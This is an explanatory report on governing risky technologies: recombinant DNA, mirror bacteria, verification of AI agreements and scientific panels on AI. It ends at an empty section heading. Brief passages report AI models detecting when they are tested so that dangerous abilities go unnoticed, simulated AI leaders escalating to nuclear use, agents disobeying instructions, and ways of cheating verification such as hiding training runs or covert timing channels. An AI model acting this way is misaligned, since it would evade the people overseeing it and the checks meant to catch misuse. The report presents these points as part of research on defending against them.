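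*Ozone and climate governance* (2018) disputes two lessons that many people drew from the Montreal Protocol for climate policy: that science drives policymaking, and that an international assessment must give governments a single scientific voice. Those lessons also influenced thinking about the UN climate panel. The Protocol only weakly supports the first lesson, because the same science was compatible with a freeze, a 50% cut or a ban.

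### A pause in genetic engineering

By 1973 biologists could splice DNA from one organism into bacteria, which copy it whenever they divide. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had already postponed an experiment of this kind because his colleagues worried about what would happen if the bacteria escaped. He had planned to insert DNA from a monkey virus that caused tumours in hamsters into *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut.

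In its July 1974 letter, the committee Berg chaired asked researchers not to give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and not to splice in DNA from animal viruses, until they understood the hazards better. It also asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to prepare guidelines. The pause was voluntary, and as far as anybody knows, researchers everywhere kept to it.

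In February 1975 about 150 people met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to decide how to resume the research. Most were molecular biologists, and some were impatient with the discussion. On the last evening a group of lawyers explained who might have to pay if a laboratory worker or a neighbour fell ill, which seems to have made the participants take the risks more seriously. They agreed that most of the work could go ahead if the containment matched the estimated risk, and that researchers should postpone a few of the most dangerous experiments.

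The NIH turned this into detailed guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines defined four levels of physical containment, from P1, an ordinary laboratory with good safety practices, to P4, a sealed one with airlocks and filtered air. They also defined three levels of biological containment, EK1 to EK3, based on how poorly the bacteria could survive outside the laboratory. At EK2, no more than about one cell in 100 million should be able to keep the new DNA going there. EK3 required further tests to confirm that the weakened bacteria behaved as expected.

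Researchers could use a less secure laboratory if they used bacteria less able to survive outside it. The guidelines allowed experiments with primate DNA in a P4 laboratory with EK2 bacteria, or in a P3 laboratory with EK3 bacteria. DNA from harmless bacteria that already swapped genes with *E. coli* needed only P1 and EK1. If a cell has a one in 1,000 chance of escaping and a one in 100 million chance of then surviving, the chance of both is one in 100 billion, as long as the two safeguards fail independently.

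Nobody had measured most of the risks behind this scheme. The NIH ranked DNA partly by how closely its source was related to humans, on the educated guess that a primate's DNA was more likely to carry a virus that could infect people. But the guidelines were easy to revise, and the NIH relaxed most of them over the next few years as experiments revealed no special danger.

The scheme worked under favourable conditions. Few laboratories could do the experiments, and most of the American ones depended on NIH grants. Companies didn't have to follow the guidelines, but they generally said they would. The main pause lasted only about seven months, and researchers expected to resume their experiments.

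### The argument over Asilomar

Critics complained that scientists had defined the problem so narrowly that only they could solve it. The organisers had left biological weapons and the genetic alteration of people off the agenda. They had invited journalists, but nobody represented the laboratory technicians or neighbours who might be exposed if engineered organisms escaped. Senator Edward Kennedy said that scientists alone had decided both to impose the moratorium and to lift it.

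Berg and other defenders replied that a meeting of a few days had to stick to questions it could settle. People who disagreed about altering human beings could still agree on what kind of laboratory an experiment needed. If the organisers had insisted on covering every issue at once, the pause might have collapsed before anyone wrote a rule. The NIH also held a public hearing before it issued the guidelines.

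This is a good reason to limit the agenda, but a weaker reason to limit who was invited. In the summer of 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, stopped some of the research at Harvard and MIT and appointed a panel of residents, none of whom worked in the field, to examine it. After months of hearings, the panel recommended letting the work proceed with a few extra safeguards, much like the scientists had. So the public could have taken part without doing any damage, and the result would have been harder to attack as self-interested.

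Congress considered several bills on genetic engineering in 1977 and passed none. Supporters of Asilomar credit the scientists with preventing clumsy legislation, while critics blame them for keeping Congress from legislating. Berg himself later warned that Asilomar's approach would come too late once company scientists dominated a field.

### Mirror bacteria

In December 2024 biologists issued another warning about their own work. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) argued that nobody should create bacteria from mirror-image molecules. Many biological molecules come in two forms that mirror each other, like left and right hands. All known life makes its DNA from right-handed parts and its proteins from left-handed ones, and a mirror bacterium would reverse both.

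Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules. Adamala and colleagues feared that many animals and plants would fail to detect or clear a mirror bacterium, and that the viruses that normally kill bacteria couldn't infect it. It might then spread like an invasive species and cause lethal infections in much of the living world. They thought nobody would be able to build one for at least a decade. The paper had 38 authors, including two Nobel laureates. Katarzyna Adamala had herself worked towards mirror cells, according to Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, so the warning is hard to dismiss as an attack by outsiders.

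The group rejected the Asilomar solution. Researchers could make a mirror bacterium depend on a nutrient found only in the laboratory, but someone else could engineer it to live without that nutrient. Adamala and colleagues therefore wanted the research to stop earlier, before anyone produced a full mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins. They did not ask for new limits on individual mirror molecules, which cannot reproduce and may be useful as long-lasting drugs. Chemists can make these molecules without the bacterium, so restraint would sacrifice few benefits.

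Researchers still disagree about where to draw the line on mirror-life research. BBC Science Focus's *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* describes a dispute over mirror ribosomes, which are mirror versions of the cell's protein-making machinery. They could make mirror drugs easier to manufacture, but would also bring a living mirror cell closer. Sebastian Oehm, who co-wrote the 2024 warning, argues that drawing the line just before the final bad outcome leaves no room for mistakes. David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, doubts the danger. He points to animal studies in which short mirror proteins provoked strong immune responses, and expects several common antibiotics to work on mirror bacteria. Researchers can test some of these claims without building a living mirror organism.

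Scientists and funders reacted quickly. After a meeting in February 2025, again held at Asilomar, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement opposing the creation of mirror life unless future research showed convincingly that it was safe. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that several American funders confirmed they would not pay for such work. The main British public funder added mirror biology to its guidance on misuse. Those who issued the warning knew of no one still trying to make a mirror bacterium.

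International bodies followed in 2026. The World Health Organization published its *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) in February, and in March the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisory board concluded that the ability to develop mirror life was growing. *GCBR Organization Updates, July 2026* (2026), a newsletter of biosecurity groups, also lists British government commitments to work on the risks and a joint statement by an American and a Chinese arms control organisation that mirror organisms should never exist.

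The clearest rule came on 20 July 2026, when the United States Government (2026) prohibited federal funding for creating mirror organisms. The ban appears in a footnote to a wider policy on research that makes microbes more dangerous. It does not cover privately funded work, which officials left for later action, or most purely computational research. The American Society for Microbiology objected to the wider policy, telling CIDRAP that the country should invest in safer laboratories and training instead of risking a ban on useful research (*Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). According to the Chinese news site Huxiu, no government had passed a law against creating mirror life as of September (*美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议*, 2026).

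The claim has had somewhat fewer independent checks than the number of organisations involved suggests. The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which grew out of the original warning, asked the US National Academies to hold a workshop on the subject. It also provides the secretariat for the Carnegie Endowment's *Mirror Life Policy Working Group*, and two of that group's four co-chairs signed the 2024 article. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) had earlier proposed starting with voluntary commitments by scientists and funders and building towards regulation, which is roughly what has happened so far.

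### How advanced AI compares

The biologists had the easiest task, because a few funders could hold back most of the work and researchers lost little by waiting. Protecting the ozone layer involved more money and more governments, but few companies made CFCs, and substitutes existed. Advanced AI also has few leading developers, but they are competing for very large profits, and their governments see military and economic advantages in the same systems. No known substitute offers most of the benefits without the risky capabilities. The table includes the ABM Treaty for comparison.

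| Case | Number of actors | Cost of restraint | Ease of checking | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile defences | Two governments | Low to moderate; defences were expensive and easy to overwhelm | Fairly easy; satellites could see large radars | 12 years from the main published proposals to a treaty |
| CFCs and ozone | A few large producers, many countries using the products | Moderate; lower once substitutes were in sight | Fairly easy, through production and trade figures | 13 years from hypothesis to treaty |
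| Genetic engineering, 1970s | A small number of laboratories, many with the same funder | Low; a short delay and some extra equipment | Moderate; colleagues and funders knew who was doing what | 2 years from the call for a pause to NIH guidelines |
| Mirror bacteria | Few laboratories with the skills, none known to be trying | Low; most benefits are available by other means | Moderate now, harder as the tools spread | 19 months from warning to a US funding ban |
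| Advanced AI | A few leading companies, mainly American and Chinese, with many others behind them | Very high, in profits, useful applications and military advantage | Hard; inspectors can find a large data centre but not see what it is training | No binding US-China limit on development; systems improve from month to month |

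## Turning research into options a government can choose between

In the ozone talks, analysts worked out how far emissions had to fall, which gave negotiators something to bargain over. Policy on advanced AI needs a lot of similar analysis. A minister might want to know whether the United States and China could slow AI development together, but no single study can answer that.

Maas's review, *Advanced AI Governance*, divides research on such questions into work that clarifies the problem, work that identifies options and work that recommends what to do.

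### From a question to a recommendation

Researchers who clarify the problem try to establish what Maas calls strategic parameters, the features of the world that determine which policies would be necessary or workable. Some are technical, such as when more capable systems will arrive and how hard they will be to make safe. Others are who is likely to build the systems, where the chips come from, and whether existing laws and public attitudes would help a new policy. Maas argues that people often favour different policies because they hold different beliefs about these parameters.

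*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines which part of an international agreement to limit AI development would become unenforceable first. It divides enforcement into three tasks: policing the chips that inspectors already monitor, tracking newly made chips, and finding hidden chips. It then considers what would happen as developers learned to build dangerous systems with less computing power.

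Inspectors could still cut the power to a monitored building. Tracking new chips would also stay feasible, because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all the advanced processors, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Hidden chips are the weak point, because satellites reliably spot data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to their owners. It looked only for large sites, and the buildings it located held only 15% of the total. A deal would therefore be easier to enforce if countries signed it while dangerous systems still needed very large data centres.

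To identify options, researchers list who could act, what each of them could do and how others might influence them. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) offers a "menu of options". One is to open official talks on military AI, building on a November 2024 agreement about AI in the command of nuclear weapons. Another, which a government could choose alongside the first or instead of it, is to put AI at the top of the agenda when the two presidents meet.

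*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty, with articles and explanatory notes, meant to stop anyone from building AI far more capable than people before it is safe to do so. A government's lawyers could object to specific clauses, which they can't do with a general call for caution. But the treaty will persuade only readers who already think the danger is extreme. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* instead lists measures meant to be acceptable to people with different views. For example, it recommends that staff at the leading AI companies press their employers to publish more about how computing power and data affect what models can do.

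Maas noted that researchers had done more organised work on the problem than on concrete proposals. The gap has narrowed, and Koopmanschap and Barten found eight proposals detailed enough to compare. But officials usually reduce this work to two or three courses of action, with a note on what each might lead to, before a minister sees it.

### A decision with invented numbers

Suppose a minister must choose between racing ahead and joining a slowdown with a rival country. Nobody knows yet whether advanced AI will be easy or hard to make safe. The scores in this table are invented, and higher is better.

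| | AI proves easy to make safe | AI proves hard to make safe |
|---|---|---|
| Race | +10 | −100 |
| Joint slowdown | +4 | −10 |

Call the probability of "hard" *p*. To find what each choice is worth on average, multiply each score by its probability and add the results:

- Racing: 10(1 − *p*) − 100*p* = 10 − 110*p*
- Slowdown: 4(1 − *p*) − 10*p* = 4 − 14*p*

The two are equal when *p* is 6.25%. The minister should race if *p* is lower and slow down if it is higher. Advisers who put *p* at 1% and 5% disagree a lot about the technology but would give the same advice, while advisers at 5% and 8% are closer together but would give opposite advice.

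Now suppose the best estimate is a 10% chance that AI is hard to make safe. Racing is worth −1 and the slowdown 2.6, so the minister slows down. If researchers could first find out for certain whether AI was hard to make safe, the minister would race in the 90% of cases where it was easy, for +10, and slow down in the other 10%, for −10. That averages 8, which is 5.4 more than slowing down without the research. This difference is the value of information, which is how much better a decision turns out on average if somebody researches a question first.

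Real research is less reliable. Suppose a test gives the right answer 80% of the time, and 100 ministers are in the same position. For 90 of them, AI is easy to make safe, and for 10 it is hard.

| Truth | Test result | Ministers | Best choice given the result | Score each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | "Easy" | 72 | Race | +10 |
| Easy | "Hard" | 18 | Slow down | +4 |
| Hard | "Easy" | 2 | Race | −100 |
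| Hard | "Hard" | 8 | Slow down | −10 |

The scores average 5.12, so the test adds 2.52 to the 2.6 the minister could expect without it. This gain is a little under half the value of perfect knowledge. Most of the shortfall comes from the two ministers who raced because of a false "easy", even though nine times as many got a false "hard". Researchers who want to improve the test should probably start by reducing its false "easy" results.

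A test that was right 60% of the time would be worth nothing here. Even after an "easy" result, the probability of "hard" would be 6.9%, so the minister would slow down whatever the result. The test has to be right more than 62.5% of the time to change the decision. If the country's loss from waiting for the test were more than 2.52, the minister would do better to decide now.

### What the numbers leave out

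The scores are political judgements. If the minister scored a failed race at −40 instead of −100, the switch would come at about 16.7%, and at *p* = 10% racing would score higher, even though the evidence was the same. The probability is also unreliable, since forecasts of AI progress have often been badly wrong.

The example also treats a joint slowdown as something one minister can choose, when the rival has to choose it too. Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained. US vice president JD Vance raised this difficulty when an interviewer asked him about pausing dangerous AI development. He said he didn't know, partly because China might not pause (quoted in a footnote in Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually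 Trusted Processors*).

Two more invented scores show how much this matters. Suppose the country slows down and the rival secretly races. If AI is easy to make safe, the country loses its lead and the result is −5. If AI is hard to make safe, the rival's system does the damage and the result is −100. At *p* = 10%, the expected score is −14.5 for a broken deal, 2.6 for a kept one and −1 for racing. The minister should then agree to slow down only if the chance that the rival keeps its word is at least 79%.

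Researchers who draw up options without considering how the rival government would score them may offer a minister choices that aren't available. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026), for example, argues that China will never accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be ready to threaten to throttle trade to get a mutual one.

### Building options from earlier agreements

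Many proposals start from an existing agreement. IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, for example, adapts the format of a channel the two countries' militaries use for maritime safety.

*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) examines five security agreements on technologies with both civilian and military uses. It compares what each agreement was for, what powers it created, who made the decisions, and what happened when a country seemed to break the rules.

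| Agreement | How members check on each other | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Inspectors visit nuclear sites and report violations | An Iranian opposition group exposed a secret nuclear programme in 2002 |
| START treaties on US and Russian nuclear arsenals | Inspections, satellites and exchanges of data | Russia stopped inspections in 2022 and suspended its participation in 2023 |
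| Chemical Weapons Convention | Routine inspections, and short-notice ones that a member can't refuse | Syria kept using chemical weapons after joining in 2013 |
| Wassenaar Arrangement on arms exports | Members exchange information but have no inspectors | Russia blocked updates to the control lists, which need everyone's consent |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Members report on themselves | The Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme with more than 50,000 staff |

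Wasil and colleagues conclude that any international agreement on AI will probably have to be based on verification. They also suggest giving the leading AI countries extra weight in decisions while keeping seats for every region, hiring technical staff who can keep up with the field, and offering members a share of the benefits. Inspection alone wouldn't be enough, since the nuclear and chemical inspectorates depend on the UN Security Council for serious enforcement, and Russia used its veto there to protect Syria.

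The five agreements are more useful as a record of how countries cheat than as evidence of which features make an agreement succeed, because they differ so much in age, size and subject. People rather than instruments exposed the Iranian and Soviet programmes. The Soviet programme was exposed by two scientists who defected, one in 1989 and the other in 1992. Five of the eight AI proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include protection for whistleblowers, and this history suggests the other three should too. In 2001 the United States rejected a plan to add checks to the Biological Weapons Convention, partly because a country could still hide work at undeclared sites, much as it could hide chips.

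Nuclear technology is by far the most popular precedent. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) identifies 43 English-language studies that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI, based on a search of two academic databases, a preprint server and the web. The studies cover the early years of a new technology, rivalry between states, international institutions and domestic safety rules.

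Critics of the nuclear analogy point out that AI has many civilian uses and that governments disagree about its dangers, whereas the effects of an atomic bomb were clear after Hiroshima. A trained model can also be copied and used by someone who never owned the chips that trained it, and nuclear technology has no equivalent. Many of the studies Hatz reviewed accept such points, and most of those that discuss an "IAEA for AI" stress the limits of the idea.

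Hatz replies that researchers mostly use the comparison in ways that don't require the two technologies to be alike. They borrow concepts from it, such as deterrence, and use it to make radical ideas respectable, since statesmen in the 1940s seriously discussed handing the bomb to an international authority. They also draw warnings from it. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American version of that idea, because it looked like a way to preserve American dominance, which is close to Salib's point about China. Another of the studies, by the philosopher Toby Ord, describes how Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project despite its heavy security. Ord concludes that a country shouldn't plan to race first and put off safety work until just before it reaches powerful AI, because its rivals would be too close behind for it to have time.

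This is a fair defence, although Hatz's method favours it. She left out work that discussed the analogy without examining a nuclear case in enough depth, and work that made no recommendations, so people who thought the whole comparison a mistake were less likely to appear among the 43. She acknowledges that we can't rerun history to test a lesson. She also suggests that AI may change so quickly that the best comparison goes out of date before researchers finish writing about it.

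### Options that need technical research first

In early 1963, as Daley recounts in *Proving the Negative* (2026), the American and Soviet positions on banning nuclear tests differed only on how many inspections each side could make per year on the other's territory. The United States wanted seven, and the Soviet Union offered three. That August they signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, where tests were easiest to mistake for earthquakes. A complete ban had been under discussion for years, but the two sides wouldn't both accept one without better seismology.

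Governments have already written AI rules that the available tools cannot fully implement. *Technical Research and Talent is Needed for Effective AI Governance* (Reuel, Soder and colleagues, 2024) compared policy documents from the European Union, the United States and China with what researchers could do, and found gaps in all three. The EU's AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission when they train a model with more than 10²⁵ calculations, but at the time nobody had a way to verify that a large training run was taking place. Chinese rules required safeguards for personal information, although researchers could still trick language models into revealing it. American officials wanted to detect AI-generated content, which was difficult unless its maker had marked it.

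Reuel and colleagues asked AI researchers to work on the missing tools and to spend more time helping governments directly. They cite older US figures showing that fewer than 1% of new AI PhDs took government jobs, while more than 65% went to companies. They also use the Boeing 737 MAX to show what can happen when a regulator doesn't understand a technology. Engineers at the US Federal Aviation Administration hadn't fully grasped the risks of one piece of its flight-control software, so the software escaped closer scrutiny before two planes crashed.

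Two years later, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) made a stronger demand. Fujimoto and Benz, who work at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, an American government laboratory, argue that nuclear verification worked because inspectors could measure something physical. One treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. No instrument can do this for a military AI model, whose dangerous feature might be a tendency to escalate a crisis. In simulations the paper cites, language models playing national leaders sometimes escalated suddenly, and a few used nuclear weapons.

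They want AI researchers to develop ways of checking military systems, study how hostile countries' AI systems could cooperate, and learn to measure whether people are losing control. They also suggest that greater computing power may be more closely tied to greater risk in military systems than in AI generally. If so, a limit on computing power could stand in for a limit on dangerous abilities. They present this as a hypothesis for researchers to test.

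Fujimoto and Benz acknowledge that arms control can expose a country's weaknesses to its enemies, and that the time for AI arms control may not have come. They also note that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026. They reply that these obstacles make the risks more urgent. They may be right, but urgency doesn't make a treaty easier to check. They make a better, narrower argument that diplomats can't negotiate a limit until somebody defines what it covers and how to measure it, and that this is work for people who understand the models. In the meantime, they favour confidence-building measures, in which rivals share information to reduce the risk of a misunderstanding.

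### Progress on verification since 2024

Verification of AI agreements has since become a research field of its own. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report led from Oxford, had contributors from more than twenty organisations, including Stanford, Harvard and a centre for nuclear non-proliferation. Most of the technical work concerns data centres that a country has declared, where inspectors need to know whether the owner is using the chips as it claims.

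Cankaya and colleagues designed a device for this. It would sit on the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world, and it would work roughly as follows:

1. The device copies all the data going in or out and computes a hash of it, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data.
2. The inspectors receive only the hashes, which reveal nothing about the company's models or customers. The company keeps the original data.
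3. Later, the inspectors pick some hashes at random, and the company has to send the matching data to a secure facility.
4. The facility reruns the work to confirm that it matches what the company declared.

If a company misreported one record in 1,000, then 3,200 random checks would catch it about 96% of the time. The device also scrambles small details, such as the timing of messages, where a cheat could hide information. Each side can watch the signals through passive optical splitters, so neither has to trust a processor the other might have tampered with. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration model to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

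Their design has gaps that other people will have to fill. It stops the results of forbidden work from leaving the data centre, but not the work itself, and somebody must make sure there are no secret transmitters or extra cables. Rerunning AI computations exactly is also difficult, because the same model can produce slightly different output each time.

Other researchers are trying to infer what a chip is doing from the electricity it draws. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) measured the current of an Nvidia H200 chip during training, ordinary use and work unrelated to AI. Some recordings included training hidden inside periods declared as ordinary use, as a cheat would probably do. The engineering firm Amodo supplied the equipment. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes the company's own pilot, which will monitor network traffic on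 a rack of H200s and recompute some of the work. It also describes a testbed run by a startup, Lucid Computing, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes what it finds, including failures. That team's results will be stronger evidence than Amodo's own optimism, because the company has an interest in the field's growth.

Limits on research itself would be harder to check, because a new training method can be written down in a notebook. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) nevertheless lists 28 mechanisms governments could try.

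American and Chinese researchers have begun to work on verification together. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published on 24 November, discusses how to turn a broad promise into a claim that somebody can check, and sorts the methods into those based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. It describes the methods as varying in maturity and calls for research that both countries can trust. Such research matters because neither government is likely to rely on a device that the other designed alone.

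Better tools can also reduce an option's drawbacks. Under the 2025 draft treaty, if inspectors can't be sure that chips aren't doing forbidden work, the owner must switch them off. With good verification, the same chips could keep serving customers, which would raise the slowdown's score above +4 in the invented example. Dean and Larsen (2026) base their proposal in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* on this idea. Companies would keep their chips running but move them away from research on more capable models. In their illustration, a slowdown cuts such research from 66% of a company's computing power to 20%, with 51% serving customers. They concede that their basic accounting method wouldn't withstand determined cheating, but estimate that extra measures could hold the error to about 6%.

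Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, lists in his newsletter several plans that such tools would make possible for policymakers, including a sudden coordinated slowdown if AI made a dangerous advance. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026), but they did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

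Naci Cankaya, who led the work on the network device, doubts that verification will change governments' minds by itself. He writes in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* that countries currently seem to think the rewards of going faster outweigh the risks. He still wants the tools ready in case leaders come to see the danger as extreme and have little time to act. The invented example supports both points. A minister who put the chance of "hard" at 3% would race even if inspectors could guarantee that the rival would comply. If bad news then raised the estimate to 10%, the minister would want a slowdown only if the rival was likely enough to comply, and by then it would be late to start designing the inspections.

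## Scientific panels that assess the evidence for governments

The minister in the invented example needed a probability that advanced AI would be hard to make safe. Research on that question is scattered across a huge number of papers, many with conflicting conclusions. Governments have therefore set up scientific panels, in which appointed experts summarise the evidence without making policy. Two now cover advanced AI. One writes the *International AI Safety Report*. The other, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, first met in March 2026.

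### From scattered studies to a text governments can cite

The best-known model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which governments created in 1988. People often compare the UN's AI panel with it, according to United Nations University's *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (2025). A panel's work usually goes through six steps:

1. Governments agree on a mandate, which sets the panel's subject and usually rules out policy recommendations.
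2. Governments, officials or the panel's chair choose the experts, often balancing nationalities as well as disciplines.
3. The experts read the published research and draft a summary. They rarely run new experiments.
4. Outside reviewers comment on the draft, and the experts revise it.
5. Somebody with the authority to do so approves the final text.
6. The panel releases the report, ideally shortly before governments meet to discuss the subject.

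In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues condensed several studies of AI and jobs into one sentence of their summary. One study from Denmark and one from the United States found no effect on overall employment. Others found that employment in the most exposed American jobs had fallen for young workers but held steady or risen for older ones. On one freelance platform, writing jobs were down 2% four months after ChatGPT came out. The summary sentence reports no overall effect so far but some signs of weaker demand for early-career workers in exposed occupations such as writing. A labour minister can quote it without having read the studies, and anyone who disputes it has to challenge the judgement of a whole panel instead of one economist.

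Governments take part in most steps of the IPCC's work. Oweke writes in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that they help define the questions, review the drafts and approve the summary for policymakers. A plenary of all member governments also sets the rules on matters such as conflicts of interest. The scientists remain responsible for assessing the evidence and writing the reports.

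Delegates go through the summary line by line, with authors present to object to wording that the full report doesn't support. This is slow and gives a reluctant government a chance to weaken the text. But a government that has approved a sentence can't easily dismiss it at the next climate negotiation. Oweke notes that approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicised.

### The International AI Safety Report

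The first edition of the report that governments requested at Bletchley came out in January 2025. More than 100 experts contributed to the second, published in February 2026. A team of over 30 wrote the text and had full control over its content. Bengio led the team, and Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl were the lead writers.

More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated experts to an advisory panel, through which governments could comment on the draft. The writers had to consider the comments but could reject them. The published list of nominating countries includes China but not the United States, although many of the writers work at American universities. Companies and civil society groups also reviewed the draft. Britain had some influence through its staff in the secretariat. But under the UK government's *International scientific report on advanced AI safety principles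 and procedures*, which covered the series' first version, the chair chose the writing group's members and the secretariat could only advise.

The report covers evidence published before December 2025. Its main findings include the following:

- AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, could reliably complete some programming jobs that take a person half an hour. A year earlier the figure was under ten minutes. The same systems still failed at simple things like counting the objects in a picture.
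- In one competition, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software.
- Several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.
- Models increasingly noticed when researchers were testing them, so a dangerous ability could go undetected.
- Twelve companies had published or updated plans for managing serious risks, but most such measures were still voluntary.

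Bengio and colleagues judged that current AI systems lacked the abilities needed to escape human control altogether, but were improving in relevant areas. They record that some experts consider human extinction plausible, while others expect that AI will never become capable enough or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The report doesn't estimate how many experts hold each view or decide between them. It identifies three conditions for a loss of control: an AI system would need the ability to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and a setting that gave it the opportunity. Experts who disagree about the overall danger can then work out which condition they disagree about.

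The report likewise traces many disagreements among economists about jobs to different assumptions about whether AI will eventually do nearly all tasks more cheaply than people.

This is a good way to decide what to research next, but it doesn't give the minister a probability. The minister's decision changed at a probability of 6.25%, but the report describes loss of control only as a risk of uncertain likelihood and potentially extreme severity. The IPCC defines its terms with numbers, so "likely" means at least a 66% chance. It can draw on long temperature records and well-tested physical models, but nobody has anything comparable for AI systems that don't exist yet.

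### The UN panel and the vote

In September 2024 UN members agreed in the Global Digital Compact to create a scientific panel on AI. The General Assembly's resolution of 26 August 2025, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*, gives the panel 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. They must produce one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year and can add shorter briefs on particular subjects. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. The panel covers only non-military AI, so it can't assess most of what arms control negotiators would want to know.

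Over 2,600 people from more than 140 countries applied to join the panel, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. Secretary-General António Guterres recommended 40 of them.

The Assembly had adopted the resolution by consensus, but in February 2026 the United States asked for a recorded vote on the panel's members. The result was 117 to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 UN members didn't vote. The American representative called the panel and its associated dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian nominee, who it said had links to a state-owned bank. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China, the Inquirer reported.

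Despite the vote, the panel has two members from the United States and two from China. But the US government, which has the most influence over advanced AI, had rejected the panel before it wrote anything. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI computing clusters.

Governments appoint the panel's members and receive its reports, but have no formal say in the text. The United Nations states that the findings are not subject to its review or approval either. Oweke recalls that developing countries wanted governments to have a limited channel for guiding the panel's administration, and that richer countries fervently opposed any. He represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, so he knows the arguments well, but he is describing a dispute his side lost.

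### The July report and the Geneva dialogue

The panel elected Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace Prize winner, as co-chairs at its first meeting on 3 March 2026. It published a preliminary report on 1 July. UN News' *‘The science is here’* (2026) called this the first global, independent scientific assessment of AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. The *International AI Safety Report* was already in its second edition, so the UN report is first only in the sense that its panel answers to every member state and covers much more than risk.

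The main warning from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) is that safeguards can't keep pace with what AI can do. The panel reports that the best AI score on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 questions written to be hard for AI, rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. Safety tests are largely designed by the companies being evaluated. There is no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow their instructions, and there is growing evidence that they sometimes don't.

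Much of the report is about who benefits from AI. American institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese ones 35 and the rest of the world 13. Models are more likely to give unsafe answers in languages with little machine-readable text than in English. In India, AI has helped screen over 600,000 people for diabetic eye disease, but the screening saved people's sight because an existing care network followed up on the results. Officials in countries that will never train a leading model may find such cases more useful than estimates of what the next one can do.

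The members express "broad consensus" on the report, but none has to endorse every point, and the text doesn't show where they disagreed. Some of the synthesis also looks hurried. The panel reports that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in jobs exposed to AI fell by about 15% in relative terms, while effects in Denmark were near zero, and takes this as evidence that the same technology has different results under different institutions. But Bengio and colleagues had cited an American study that also found no overall effect, so part of the difference may come from which workers the researchers counted.

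The ban on recommendations is also hard to follow. A finance minister would probably see a request for money in the panel's statement that including more languages requires targeted investment, and in its suggestion that national AI safety institutes may help build governments' capacity.

The report went to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which held its first full session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The dialogue brings governments together with companies, researchers and civil society, and has no power to regulate. Its co-chairs write a summary of each session. The General Assembly asked the co-chairs of the second dialogue, to be held in New York in 2027, to also consult governments on "common understandings" about priorities. The panel's next annual report is due at that dialogue in May, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page.

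### The brief on the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident

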